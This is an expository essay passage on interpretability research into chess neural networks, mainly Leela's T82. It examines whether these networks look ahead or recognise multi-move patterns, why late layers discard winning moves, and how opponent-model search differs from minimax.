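Random moves for both sides produce about nine tenths of the improvement, as long as the positions result from those moves. Choosing good moves instead adds less than 2 points. The model seems to benefit mainly from learning how moves change the board, and only a little from learning what a good opponent would play.

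A version that generated future moves without the positions between them reached only 15.1%, worse than the one-step policy. Another version generated the first move and then only positions, and reached 41.2%, almost the same as the full model. Positions reveal which moves connect them, so this second version could still represent the opponent's reply without a separate output for it.

Ye and colleagues trained a single model on lines of different lengths, then varied how far ahead it generated when choosing a move. This helps separate the effect of *learning* to generate a line from the effect of *generating* one before each move. When the model generated only the first move, it agreed with Stockfish in 34.7% of positions, compared with 23.4% for a model that had never learned to continue the line. Agreement rose to 38.1% when it also generated the next position and the reply, but fell slightly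 when it continued further. The comparison between 23.4% and 34.7% is not exact because the two models encoded the order of the symbols differently. Still, much of the benefit appears to come from training, as in KataGo, where the predicted reply is not used to choose the move.

After training on 100,000 games, 99.7% of DiffuSearch's predicted replies are legal, but only 32.5% match Stockfish's choice, compared with 48.7% for its first move. After training on 10,000 games, 20.7% of the replies match, and the position DiffuSearch generates after its first move is consistent with that move only 37% of the time. Its large improvement over the one-step policy after 10,000 games therefore cannot depend on always generating a correct line.

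Ye and colleagues do not report the accuracy of predicted replies separately for correct and incorrect first moves. It is therefore unclear whether DiffuSearch, after a mistaken first move, predicts a weak reply that lets the move work, as the video model that Razlighi and colleagues studied tends to do.

### Whose replies the network learns

Each of these networks learns to predict the replies of the player that produced its training data. Tian and Zhu's network learned from human Go games and also received the opponent's rank, so its predictions could vary with playing strength. KataGo learns from its own search, and DiffuSearch learns from Stockfish.

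The training objective rewards matching these players, whether or not they play well. If the people in the records recapture in 80% of similar positions, the ideal output assigns the recapture a probability of 80%, even if a quiet defence is better. With Stockfish as the source, the most likely reply is usually close to the best one, though a network may still learn to predict it from familiar patterns rather than by looking ahead. For KataGo, predicting the opponent means predicting what KataGo itself would play from the other side.

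Networks that learn to predict replies tend to play better, which makes it more plausible that information about replies would be useful to T82. But the results do not show that T82 learns this information without being trained to predict replies. The benefit of reply prediction in KataGo could even suggest that training on the player's own moves leaves something about the reply unlearned, or teaches it more slowly. This is weak evidence about T82, which plays a different game and has a different design.

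A more direct test would be to train two networks that differ only in whether they have a reply target, and apply the same probe to the activations of both. If the probe recovered the reply equally well from each, ordinary training would be enough to produce the information. If it did much better on the network with the target, the other network would probably represent the reply less fully or in a less accessible form. Wu's two versions of KataGo are such a pair, but Wu compared only their playing strength.

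## Look-ahead or recognition of multi-move patterns

An experienced player can find the knight sacrifice on g6 without calculating, because the king on h8, the covered escape square on g8 and the rook that can reach the h-file form a familiar pattern. The player only has to check that nothing else in the position stops the sacrifice from working. A commenter on the post by Jenner and colleagues argued that Leela may find the move in the same way, by recognising a *multi-move pattern*, a stored configuration that signals a good move because a known sequence usually follows. The network would not have to work through the sequence.

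### The objection step by step

The commenter used the example with the rook on h4, and the argument has four steps:

1. From many games, a network can learn that the knight move to g6 is often good when Black's king is on h8, a white queen or bishop covers g8, and a white rook or queen can reach the h-file.
2. The move sometimes fails in such positions, so training adds conditions. A black knight on g2 could take the rook on h4, and a black bishop on d2 could drop back to h6 and block the file.
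3. The pattern now depends on h4, because the rook must be able to land there. Patching h4 would remove information that the pattern needs, and a probe could learn that a sacrifice on g6 goes with a later move to h4.
4. The experiments would therefore give the same results whether the network calculates the line or recognises it.

The commenter concluded that these methods cannot distinguish the two explanations even in principle, because both require the same information about h4 and differ only in how the network arrives at it.

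The first three steps are plausible. Sandmann and colleagues cite research in which neural networks solved arithmetic problems with many separate rules of thumb instead of a general method, so a network that performs a seemingly algorithmic task has not necessarily learned an algorithm. Their replication of the look-ahead experiments does not answer the objection, because it uses the same kinds of patching, ablation and probing. Jenner told Filan that his team could not think of another explanation for the intervention results, but that it was hard to be sure none existed.

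Part of the disagreement is about what counts as look-ahead. A pattern that marks h4 as the rook's next square could meet the modest definition that Jenner and colleagues use. The commenter uses the term for a general procedure that predicts a move, works out the resulting position and evaluates it, even in positions unlike any in the training data. The experiments support look-ahead in the modest sense much better than in the commenter's sense.

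### How general a pattern can be

Jenner answered that pattern recognition and look-ahead lie on a continuous scale. Suppose the training data contain a position in which a bishop on h6 blocks a rook's mate from h4. The network might learn this for h4 alone, or also for a rook on h3, for any rook on the h-file, for any mate by a rook, or for mates by bishops as well. It might even apply the idea to a rook that traps a queen. Each step makes the pattern more general, and Jenner saw no point at which it would become an algorithm. He guessed that Leela is somewhere in the middle.

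The commenter replied that a network can contain general parts without being able to combine them in new ways. Leela probably has parts that compute where a bishop on d2 can go. But if no training position showed a piece blocking the rook's mate, nothing in training would have led a network that relied on patterns to connect the bishop with the knight move. A network that looked ahead would reach the position after the rook's move, compute that the bishop can block, and reject the sacrifice.

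Jenner's main evidence for generality is that the same parts of Leela, such as L12H12 and the heads that follow piece movements, work in many different positions. This makes it very unlikely that Leela relies on a table of memorised positions. But many separately learned patterns could share the same heads. For example, L12H12 might carry the information that a follow-up on h4 works, while earlier layers establish this using a different set of conditions for each kind of tactic.

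*Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* goes further and suggests that networks can develop planning strategies "applicable to novel situations". T82 treats the 3rd and 5th moves similarly, which fits this view, but its dependence on particular capture patterns fits the commenter's. The paper's puzzles also come from the ordinary Lichess database, so they do not show how T82 would handle a kind of tactic missing from its training.

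### A test on composed problems

In September 2024, the same commenter published a test based on Leela's value head. If the policy picks the first move of a mating sequence because the network has calculated the mate, the value head should predict a high chance of winning. That prediction could stay moderate or low if the policy picks the move because it resembles good moves in similar positions.

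The test used composed problems, which people invent rather than take from games. Their positions are often unusual and their moves hard to guess, so stored patterns should help less. The critic collected 193,704 problems from the website of Schwalbe, the German association for chess composition, then removed those with invented rules and checked the solutions with Stockfish. This left 54,424 problems, all with White to move and win.

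In many of these, White is so far ahead that almost any sensible move wins and the difficulty lies in finding the *fastest* win, which Leela's training does not reward. The critic therefore kept only the 1,895 problems with a single winning move. Of these, 1,274 were mates in fewer than ten moves by White. (A "mate in two" counts only White's moves, so the example with the rook on h4 is one, although the line has three moves in total.)

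Leela's policy found the first move in slightly more than half of the 1,895 problems. Three other results led the critic to doubt that it had calculated the solutions:

- **Depth.** Leela found the first move *more* often in longer mates. For a player who calculates, longer mates are usually harder.
- **Confidence.** In mates where Leela found the first move, the value head gave White about a 40% chance of winning, whatever the length of the mate. Where Leela missed the move, the figure was about 30%.
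- **Material.** Even when Leela found the first move, its average predicted chance of winning fell to zero in problems where White had far fewer pieces. A player who had found a forced mate would ignore the missing pieces.

The result on depth is the weakest of the three. As the critic pointed out, composers of short mates have few later moves in which to surprise the solver, so they probably make the first move more surprising. Cruz's results also suggest that T82 looks ahead about seven moves, or a mate in four, so Leela must usually find the first move of a longer mate in some other way, even if it looks ahead well in shorter ones.

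The predicted chances of winning are stronger evidence against look-ahead, because a surprising first move should not stop the value head from detecting a mate, but they still leave room for some calculation. If Leela gave 100% whenever it had calculated the mate and 30% otherwise, an average of 40% would mean that it had calculated one in seven of the mates it solved. These assumptions are crude, but they show that the average is consistent with look-ahead in a minority of the problems. The critic accepted that Leela might combine the two, relying mostly on patterns, but considered deliberate calculation ruled out as the explanation for a substantial part of its success on puzzles.

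### Jenner's replies

Jenner thought that many of the composed problems were too hard for Leela, but that it could still get the first move right by "luck", meaning that the move looks natural even to a player who doesn't see why it wins. If so, we would expect some correct first moves to be followed by a low predicted chance of winning, and these cases would show little about problems that Leela can solve.

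His team had filtered its puzzles to exclude such cases. If T82 finds a first move that Little Demon 2 misses, T82 is more likely to have detected the tactic. The filter also covered the player's later moves, whereas the critic counted only the first.

The critic had considered a similar filter but expected people to object that it would select problems on which this type of network does badly. That objection would be fair for a test of how many problems Leela solves, but it matters less when comparing Leela's policy with its value on the problems it does solve. The same comparison would be more informative on the puzzles from the look-ahead study, because L12H12 affects the value output on those puzzles about as much as it affects the policy.

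Jenner also disagreed that the test rules out a substantial role for look-ahead, because the test too covers a narrow kind of position. But he found it quite plausible that look-ahead explains only a small part of Leela's strength, and said he was arguing that its computation has a particular structure.

By the end of their exchange, Jenner and the critic agreed on much. The critic expected a network that learns a real search algorithm to reach a point where it starts to need less stored knowledge, as happens in small networks trained on toy tasks. Neither thought Leela had reached this point, and Jenner expected most of its parameters to store knowledge and patterns. He still thought Leela was far from both a table of memorised positions and a tree search without rules of thumb. He also said he knew of no experiment for which he and the critic would clearly predict different results.

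### Withholding a pattern

The commenter had earlier proposed a cleaner experiment. Researchers would train a network to choose moves and to predict whether a position leads to forced mate. They would remove one tactical pattern from the mate-prediction training data but keep it in the move data, so the network would still learn to play the right moves. A network that could look ahead could follow those moves to the final position and recognise the mate, but one that relied on stored patterns would never have learned to associate the removed pattern with mate.

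Jenner expected a network to pass this test when the missing pattern was narrow, but was less sure about a broad one, such as all back-rank mates. He also pointed out that the two outputs usually share most of the network, so what the network learns about a pattern for choosing moves could help it predict mate without any look-ahead. Withholding the pattern from both outputs would avoid this problem, but researchers would also have to find and remove every close variant.

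### Unfamiliar positions and altered rules

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) ran an experiment close to this design in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*. They trained a transformer with 270 million parameters on about 528 million positions from Lichess games, each labelled with Stockfish's best move. Before training, they removed about 2.5 million positions that can arise only after a pawn promotion, such as those with three white queens or with two bishops of one side on squares of the same color. They then tested the model on these and other unfamiliar kinds of positions. The model chose one move per position without search and was not restricted to legal moves.

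| Positions | Legal moves | First choice matches Stockfish | Whole puzzle solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 58.8% |
| Puzzles with unfamiliar sets of pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% | 54.7% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.45% | 22.7% | Not applicable |
| Kings with 2–4 white rooks and 3–15 white knights | 90.2% | 2.0% | Not applicable |

The model did almost as well on the unfamiliar puzzles as on ordinary ones. With 1,000 puzzles in each group, the 4-point gap in whole puzzles solved is less than twice its standard error, so it could be due to chance. This is evidence that the model doesn't rely on memorised positions, but it could still be recognising multi-move patterns. An extra queen often plays no part in the tactic, and the training data may contain the same mate thousands of times with one queen on the board. On Jenner's scale, this is closer to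 moving the rook from h4 to h3 than to inventing a new defence.

The sharp drop in the model's score on boards full of knights and rooks is also ambiguous. White is so far ahead on these boards that many moves probably win, but the score only measures agreement with Stockfish. The model could choose a winning move and still be marked wrong, as in the composed problems with an overwhelming advantage.

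Mészáros and colleagues also had the model play whole games against five weakened versions of Stockfish. The model finished third of the six players in standard chess but fifth in Chess960, which shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns. Against people and programs on Lichess, its ratings in the two forms of chess were almost equal, at 1550 and 1571. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that Stockfish searches equally well in both, while human players also lose the benefit of memorised openings. The drop against Stockfish therefore suggests the model relies partly on familiar positions.

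In Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, the model finished last. It won 31 of 250 games as White. The paper reports 76 wins from 250 games as Black, but its results table implies 45, and 76 appears to be the total for both colors. Black wins by capturing every white piece, and the model's input does not include this new aim. Even a network with excellent look-ahead would play badly if it judged the resulting positions by the aim of standard chess.

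Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, tested general-purpose language models on well-known opening positions, positions reached by 20 random moves, and boards with the kings and up to ten other pieces per side placed at random. The models played worse as the positions became less familiar. On the boards with randomly placed pieces, models with little or no step-by-step reasoning did no better than random legal play, and illegal moves became much more common.

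These language models read a position as text and learned chess as one subject among many, so their failures are weak evidence about Leela. But researchers could usefully apply the same method to T82. They could generate boards with randomly placed pieces, select positions with a single winning line, give them to T82, and apply a probe trained on ordinary puzzles. If the probe still found the 3rd move, and patching that move's target square still lowered the odds of the 1st move, stored patterns would be a much less convincing explanation. A failure would be harder to interpret, because T82 might look ahead correctly and then misjudge the strange position it reached.

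### A stored reply

The objection weakens claims about the opponent's reply more than claims about the network's own later moves. Black's capture on g6 can be part of the pattern. A network could store the configuration in which the sacrifice works, including the pawn on h7 and the covered square on g8, without working out or comparing Black's legal moves. A probe could still decode the reply from the activations, because the pattern and the capture occur together.

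Patching gives no clear sign that T82 depends on the reply's square, so the evidence that it predicts a reply comes mainly from probes. Those probes should succeed whether T82 looks ahead or recognizes multi-move patterns.

Even correct responses to what the opponent could do can come from stored conditions rather than look-ahead. On the unfamiliar puzzles, the model trained by Mészáros and colleagues tried to move a *pinned* piece, one that shields its own king from attack, in only 4 of the 342 positions that contained one. In one of the four, it chose a queen move that would have given mate but exposed its own king. Avoiding such moves keeps the opponent from attacking the king, but a model could avoid them with a simple rule about pieces standing between a king and an attacker.

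The bishop on d2 offers a better test, because its block on h6 is a future move by the opponent. Researchers could train a network without any positions in which a bishop blocks a mate along a file, and then add the bishop to the example. If the probability of the knight move fell sharply, but fell much less when the bishop stood where it could not reach h6, that would be good evidence that the network computes a defence it has not stored. It would have to combine the bishop's movement with a position that had not yet arisen. To show that the network also picks the better defence, the test would need at least two defences of different strength.

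## When the network finds the winning move and plays another

A network can find a winning line, by calculation or by a stored pattern, and still choose a different move. Jenner and colleagues could not observe this because they studied only puzzles that T82 solved. Sandmann and colleagues examined puzzles that T82 gets wrong. In thousands of them, the winning move has the highest probability at some intermediate layer but not at the output.

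### Reading a policy from every layer

Their method extends the *logit lens*, which researchers first used on language models. The logit lens applies a network's output stage to the activations of an earlier layer, to estimate what the network would answer if the remaining layers added nothing. T82 rescales its activations after every step, so its output stage cannot take them directly from an earlier layer. Sandmann and colleagues therefore pass the activations through the remaining layers, keeping the rescaling but replacing everything those layers would add with zero. The result is a probability for every legal move. They number the 15 layers from 0 to 14, so layer 13 is the second to last.

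T82's provisional policies play recognisable chess that improves with depth. They could have been meaningless, because the lens assumes that earlier layers store information in the format the output stage expects, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, points out. In a tournament, the policy read after layer 0 had a rating of 609, compared with 993 after layer 5, 1117 after layer 11, 1670 after layer 13 and 2268 for the full network. The last layer therefore improves T82's play by about 600 points overall, even though it removes the right move in some puzzles.

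One of these puzzles is a mate in two for Black, which begins with the queen capturing on f1:

| Policy read after | Queen captures on f1 | Queen retreats to c8 | Queen retreats to d7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 45.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Layer 6 | 47.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Layer 12 | 88.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Layer 13 | 30.6% | 2.4% | 7.4% |
| Layer 14 (output) | 5.8% | 37.0% | 24.7% |

T82 plays the losing retreat to c8. But the table does not show that the earlier layers had calculated the mate. After layer 0, the queen's four possible captures share 98% of the probability, so the policy at that layer apparently just favours captures, one of which happens to be right. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability tools for non-experts, similarly warns that the lens indicates what information is present at a layer, not what the network uses.

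### What counts as a forgotten puzzle

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle *forgotten* if the correct first move has the highest probability at some intermediate layer but not at the output. They applied the filters from the original look-ahead study and also required T82 to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the game reaches them. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones, so forgetting is common in positions of this kind. They also found forgotten puzzles in every other Leela network they tested.

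Forgotten puzzles include those in which the right move ranked first only briefly, perhaps because of a preference for captures. At layer 13, the right move has the highest probability in only 44% of forgotten puzzles. The share rises to 63.4% partway through layer 14, after the attention heads have exchanged information between squares. Only the *feed-forward* step then remains, which processes each square separately. In most forgotten puzzles, this step removes the right move from first place.

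### Look-ahead in forgotten puzzles

To find out whether look-ahead had failed in these positions, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the three original tests.

Patching gave the same pattern as in solved puzzles, but with smaller effects. Sandmann and colleagues attribute the difference to the correct move's lower starting probability, which has less room to fall. The median starting probability is 15.9% in forgotten puzzles and 79.5% in solved ones.

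The attention head L12H12 again links the target squares of the third and first moves. Zeroing the single attention weight between those squares lowers the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of these positions. In the mate in two above, it reduces the probability of the capture on f1 from 5.8% to 1.0%.

A probe identified the 3rd move in up to 79% of forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% of solved ones. Probes on a network with random parameters also did worse on the forgotten puzzles, so part of the gap may come from the puzzles themselves. Sandmann and colleagues had to give the probe the target square of the correct 1st move, because T82 chooses a different move. The probe therefore predicts the 3rd move that would follow the winning move, not the line T82 is about to play.

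These tests do not show whether look-ahead caused the right move to rank first. Sandmann and colleagues tested this on 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which the right move ranked first at layer 13 and patching the 3rd move's square had an unusually large effect. Zeroing the L12H12 weight removed the right move from first place in 29.9% of them, while zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights did so in only 9.8%. Zeroing the L12H12 weight and cutting a similar link in another head, L13H3, raised the share to 44.4%. They regard these figures as lower bounds, since the information may travel by other routes. The figures are good evidence that some of the provisional solutions depend on look-ahead, but they do not establish it for the rest. A stored multi-move pattern could also use the same link.

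The value head's estimates give some reason to doubt that T82 has solved these puzzles internally. In the puzzle position, it gives the player a 21.6% chance of winning on average and rates a loss as more likely than a win. The figure rises to 75.6% only when the network receives the position after the correct move as a new input. A network that had calculated a forced win should arguably rate the original position higher.

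Sandmann and colleagues explain the low figure by what the value head learns to predict, which is the result of play by an engine like Leela, not the result of perfect play. The value of a position should then equal the average value of the positions that follow, weighted by the policy:

V(s) = Σ π(m) · V(s after m)

Here π(m) is the probability the policy gives to move *m*, and each V is measured from the player's side. The average chance of winning calculated this way is 23.0%, close to the value head's 21.6%. The correct move contributes 12.8 percentage points of this, since T82 gives that move 16.9% on average and usually wins afterwards. The low value is therefore expected from a network that will probably play the wrong move. It also means the value head provides no independent evidence that T82 found the win.

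### A shift towards safe moves

In 87.3% of forgotten puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice, meaning that the player falls behind in material at some point in the line. The correct first move is a check in 76.9% of them and a capture in 77.9%. In 68.3%, T82 plays a quiet move instead.

This suggested to Sandmann and colleagues that the late layers favour safe play. To measure this, they used Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation terms, as McGrath and colleagues had done for AlphaZero. For a term *c*, the preference of layer ℓ's policy is

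Δc(ℓ) = Σ π(m) · [c(s after m) − c(s)]

A policy's preference for a term is how much that term would change on average if the player drew a move from the policy. Suppose a policy gives 70% probability to a move that improves the king's safety by 20 points and 30% to one that worsens it by 10. Its preference for king safety is 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 10 = 11.

Sandmann and colleagues calculated these preferences for 10,000 positions from games between computers. The early and middle layers favour moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. The late layers increasingly favour moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. This shift coincides with the sharp rise in playing strength, so safe play probably works well in most positions.

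### Steering against the opponent's threats

A shift in preferences does not show that it causes the forgetting. Sandmann and colleagues tested this by *steering*, which adds a fixed list of numbers to the activations to strengthen or weaken a preference. For each term and layer, they proceeded as follows:

1. They took 10,000 positions from computer games and calculated how a small change in each activation would alter the final policy's preference for the term.
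2. They averaged the results over all positions and all 64 squares, which gave one list of 768 numbers, and scaled it to length 1. This is the direction *v*.
3. They added a multiple of *v* to the activations *h* on every square and let the remaining layers run: h′ = h + α · L · v. Here L is the average length of the activations on a square at that layer, and α sets the strength and sign.
4. They tried 12 values of α between −1.5 and 1.5, chose the best on a random half of 10,000 general puzzles, and measured its success on the other half. They repeated this for 200 random splits.

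The best setting reduced the weight on limiting the opponent's threats, at layer 13 with α = −0.5. This is a substantial intervention, since the added vector is half as long as the activations it changes. Random directions tuned in the same way helped much less. The best setting recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles in the larger set, which was not used to choose it.

That figure cannot include any puzzles lost to steering, because T82 fails every puzzle in the set without it. On the general puzzles, T82 with steering solved 519 that it had previously missed and failed 129 that it had previously solved. Its success rate on puzzles not used to choose α rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. Aggressive play works more often in puzzles than in ordinary positions, so steering might well weaken T82 over a whole game.

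The published percentages imply that only about 280 of the 519 puzzles gained by steering were forgotten ones, and that no layer had solved the other 240 or so. Making T82 play more aggressively therefore seems to help with puzzles in general, whether or not it had already found the solution.

Steering might also help simply because it favours captures and checks. Sandmann and colleagues found that terms which distinguish these moves tend to work better for steering, with correlations of about 0.4. Three of the four safety-related terms, including the opponent's threats, recovered more than this relation predicts. The fourth, the safety of the player's own king, exceeded the prediction only slightly. A general bias towards forcing moves therefore explains part of the effect, but probably not all of it.

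Steering in an early layer gives further evidence that the last layer causes much of the forgetting. The network solved 92.1% of the general puzzles when the weight on the opponent's exposed king was increased at layer 2. In the forgotten puzzles that it now solved, the right move's probability changed little through the middle layers, and about three quarters of the gain in its log odds came in the last layer.

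### What search would have taught the network

T82 was trained to match the results of search, not to solve puzzles, so if search also favored the quiet moves, T82 would only be doing what its training rewarded. Sandmann and colleagues checked this by running the search from Leela's training on every forgotten puzzle, with the original settings. The search stopped after a median of 861 visits, and on average 93.1% of the visits went to the correct move. The correct move received the most visits in 99.4% of puzzles.

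The training target would therefore have strongly favoured the solution. Layer 13 has a lower loss against that target than the output does in 77.5% of forgotten puzzles, but in only 7.3% of solved ones, using the same loss that trains the policy. Sandmann and colleagues conclude that the failure comes from the network and not from its training objective.

The conclusion holds for the objective applied to each position separately. But training reduces the average loss over the training positions, which most likely did not include these puzzles. A preference for safe moves can lower that average and still be wrong in a rare position where a sacrifice wins. The objective may therefore have helped create the preference without correcting it in these puzzles.

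The full engine plays the correct move in 53.7% of forgotten puzzles when its search can examine 8 positions, and in 97.8% when it can examine 800. A version that takes its policy from layer 13 solves 75.3% of them with 8 positions, so the last layer increases the amount of search needed to find these solutions.

### Threats are not predicted replies

Stockfish's term for the opponent's threats is a hand-written score for the current board, not a prediction of the opponent's reply. The steering direction is even less specific. Sandmann and colleagues added the same 768 numbers to every square in every puzzle, so those numbers cannot represent a particular reply, such as a pawn on h7 capturing on g6.

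The steering result fits two accounts of how T82 handles the reply. T82 might represent the recapture and the winning 3rd move correctly, but rate the sacrifice too low because giving up a piece usually loses. Or its late layers might respond to a defence that does not exist, which would be an error in the predicted reply. The first account seems likelier for these puzzles, since the filter kept only those with an obvious reply. Researchers could test this by training a probe for the reply on the forgotten puzzles and checking whether the probe's output changes in the last layer or under steering.

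The forgotten puzzles also limit what a successful probe for the reply can prove. The probe for the 3rd move is right in up to 79% of them, yet T82 starts a different line every time. A line that a probe can decode may therefore not determine the network's move, and the same is true of the replies that Cruz decoded.

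## A best reply in a game tree and a model of a particular opponent

If a probe found Black's capture on g6 in T82's activations, T82 might represent the capture because it is Black's best move or because a certain kind of opponent tends to play it. The probe result alone would not show which. In the example with the rook on h4, Black has only one legal reply, so the best move and the predicted move must be the same, but in most positions they can differ. Game-playing programs can compute either kind of reply with an explicit search, and the formulas they use show what information each kind requires.

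### Two formulas for the reply

Let V(m, r) be the player's own evaluation of the position after the 1st move *m* and the reply *r*. Under minimax, the value of *m* is the minimum of V(m, r) over the replies, so

reply(m) = the r with the lowest V(m, r)

The best reply in a game tree needs no parameters of its own. A player who can evaluate positions for one side can find the opponent's best reply by looking for the worst outcome for that side, and the formula has no term that could vary between opponents. Carmel and Markovitch (1994), in *The M\* Algorithm*, point out that minimax programs therefore play the same way against a novice as against an expert.

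*Opponent-model search* adds a second evaluation. Donkers (2003), in *Nosce Hostem*, a thesis on such methods, recounts that research groups in Haifa and Maastricht developed it independently in 1993. Let U(m, r) be how highly the opponent rates the position after the reply. Then

reply(m) = the r with the highest U(m, r)

value(m) = V(m, reply(m))

The opponent chooses moves by one evaluation function, U, and the player judges the results by another, V. *Potential Applications of Opponent-Model Search* (Iida, Uiterwijk and colleagues, 1993) uses U to anticipate the opponent's errors. The resulting move need not be the best one under minimax, but it may do better against that particular opponent.

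If U is V with the sign reversed, both formulas give the same value. Minimax is therefore the special case in which the player assumes that the opponent uses the player's own evaluation with the sign reversed. The formulas also agree whenever the reply with the highest U is the one with the lowest V, even if U and V disagree about everything else. A probe that recovers the reply can distinguish the formulas only in positions where the opponent's preferred reply is not the worst one for the player.

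### An opponent who may miss the refutation

Suppose that a player must choose between two moves, and that positive numbers favour the player:

| 1st move | Reply | Value for the player |
|---|---|---|
| A | The refutation | −1 |
| A | Anything else | +9 |
| B | Any reply | +1 |

Minimax values A at −1 and therefore picks B. Now suppose that the opponent finds the refutation with probability *q*. On average, A is then worth

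(−1) · q + 9 · (1 − q) = 9 − 10q

which is more than B's +1 whenever q is below 0.8. Against an opponent who finds the refutation half the time, A is worth 4.

Both calculations use the same evaluations of the same positions, but only the second uses q, which depends on the opponent and can't be worked out from the board or the rules. Minimax is equivalent to setting q to 1 for every opponent. If q is 0.95 for one opponent and 0.4 for another, A is worth −0.5 against the first and 5 against the second, so the better move depends on the opponent even in the same position.

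An early proposal by Reibman and Ballard, which Donkers describes, derives such probabilities from a single measure of the opponent's reliability, P. It ranks the replies from best to worst and gives the reply of rank *k* a probability proportional to

(1 − P)^(k − 1) · P

With two replies, the best one has probability q = 1 / (2 − P). When P = 1, the opponent never errs and the model reduces to minimax. A becomes the better move once P falls below 0.75. Donkers objects that the formula does not account for the difficulty of the position. A hidden refutation and an obvious recapture get the same probability if both rank first, although weaker players will miss the refutation far more often.

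A separate evaluation U can represent that difference. Suppose that the refutation of A is a quiet move and the main alternative wins a pawn. An opponent who only counts pieces will take the pawn, so opponent-model search values A at +9. Donkers, Uiterwijk and van den Herik's *Probabilistic Opponent-Model Search* extends the method to use several opponent models at once when the player is unsure what kind of opponent they face. If there is a 70% chance that the opponent finds the quiet move and a 30% chance that they take the pawn, q is 0.7 and A is worth 2.

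### What a program gains and risks

Donkers describes a small game in which knowledge of an opponent turns a loss into a win. Two players take turns removing one, two or three matches from a pile of five, and whoever takes the last match wins. The first player can always win by starting with one. But suppose the first player never takes three, and the second player knows this. After the first player takes one, the second player also takes one, leaving three. The first player needs to take all three but takes only one or two, and the second player takes the rest.

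In this game, relying on the model can't hurt the second player, because every move loses against perfect play. In the choice between A and B, however, a wrong model can lead to a worse result. Donkers defines the *risk* as the difference between what minimax guarantees and what the player gets if the opponent evaluates positions as the player does. If the player chooses A hoping for +9, the risk is 1 − (−1) = 2 and the *possible gain* is 9 − 1 = 8. Choosing A gives a better average result than B if the opponent misses the refutation more than 2 / (2 + 8) = 20% of the time, which is the same threshold as before.

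These figures depend on the player's own evaluations being correct. In chess, +9 and −1 would be estimates, so a program could be mistaken about the position as well as about the opponent. Donkers also reports Jansen's analysis of a player with perfect knowledge of the game facing a fallible opponent. Even then, speculation helps only if the player predicts the opponent's moves accurately enough and the opponent makes neither too few nor too many mistakes.

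Playing for mistakes makes more sense for a player who is already losing, and *Opponent Modelling and Commercial Games* suggests that such a player aim for positions where the opponent is more likely to go wrong. Jansen studied this in endgames with a king and queen against a king and rook, where a human had the queen and a computer with a table of perfect play had the rook. One of his rules chooses among equally good moves by counting the opponent's options. If one move leaves the human only one winning reply out of 20 and another leaves ten out of 20, the computer plays the move that leaves one. The rule relies on a general fact about fallible opponents, so it treats them all alike.

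At the time of Donkers' thesis, nobody had used opponent-model search in a tournament program, and he concluded that it was less widely applicable than researchers had expected. Chess programmers instead adjusted their programs by hand before a game. They could prepare openings that had troubled the opponent, make the evaluation more aggressive or more defensive, or change the *contempt factor*, which sets how good a position must be for the program to decline a draw. These adjustments depend on the opponent, but they do not give the program a prediction of the opponent's next move.

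### When the opponent also has a model

An opponent may choose a reply partly by predicting what the player will do next. *Incorporating Opponent Models into Adversary Search* (Carmel and Markovitch, 1996) therefore defines an opponent model as an evaluation and the opponent's model of the player. That model can contain a model of the opponent, and so on to any depth. Plain opponent-model search stops after one step. It assumes that the opponent plays minimax using the evaluation U and does not realise that the player evaluates positions differently.

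Sang and Chen (2008), in *Beyond Minimax*, object that this gives one player an advantage for no good reason. They constructed a game tree in which the two players evaluate the final positions differently, and worked out the result for different states of knowledge:

| What the players know | Player's result (higher is better) | Opponent's result (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither knows the other's evaluation | 4 | 7 |
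| The player knows the opponent's | 10 | 3 |
| Each knows the other's | 3 | 8 |
| As above, and the player knows that the opponent knows | 9 | 4 |

In the third case, both players do worse than if neither knew anything about the other. Each assumes that the other knows nothing about it, so both predict the wrong moves. Both can do worse only because their evaluations are not exact opposites, which they need not be in an unfinished game even though the final results in chess are. An accurate U can therefore still predict the wrong reply if the opponent is anticipating the player's plans.

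### The opponent in Leela's training

Leela's training falls between minimax and a model of a particular opponent. In the self-play games that Sandmann and colleagues describe, a Leela network guides the moves of both sides, so training should mostly favor learning the replies of a player like T82 itself, namely the earlier model that used search to produce T82's training records.

Because the search averages over the positions it visits instead of taking the minimum, it can overrate A for a while. Suppose that it examines A many times and spends a share *f* of those visits on the refutation. Leaving aside other details, the average value of A is

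9 − 10f

This is the earlier formula with f in place of q, but the share f depends on how far the search has progressed, not on how often any opponent would find the move. At first, f may be low because the policy gives the refutation too low a probability, but it rises as further search raises the refutation's estimated value. Once f exceeds 0.8, A scores lower than B. With enough visits, f approaches 1 and the result approaches minimax.

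The value head brings in something closer to a real q. The policy-weighted average that Sandmann and colleagues used to explain its low estimates in forgotten puzzles should also apply at the opponent's turn, since the network handles both turns in the same way. The value of the position after the 1st move should then be

V(m) = Σ π(r | m) · V(m, r)

where π(r | m) is the probability that a player like Leela would answer *m* with *r*, and both values are from the first player's side. If such a player misses the refutation of A in 30% of similar positions, the value head should learn to rate A at about 2 on the example's scale, and so above B. The figure of 30% is a fact about an opponent, but about only one kind of opponent, and T82 has no means of replacing it with another.

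T82's input does not identify the opponent. Without the game history, a given board always produces the same activations, whether the opponent is a beginner or a grandmaster. Those activations may represent the reply of a typical opponent from the training data, but not how one opponent differs from another. The history that the original T82 receives might include a blunder that reveals a weak player. But T82's training records came from games between sides of about equal strength, so learning to predict a weak reply from one side's earlier mistakes would have helped little in training.

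### A player's own blind spots

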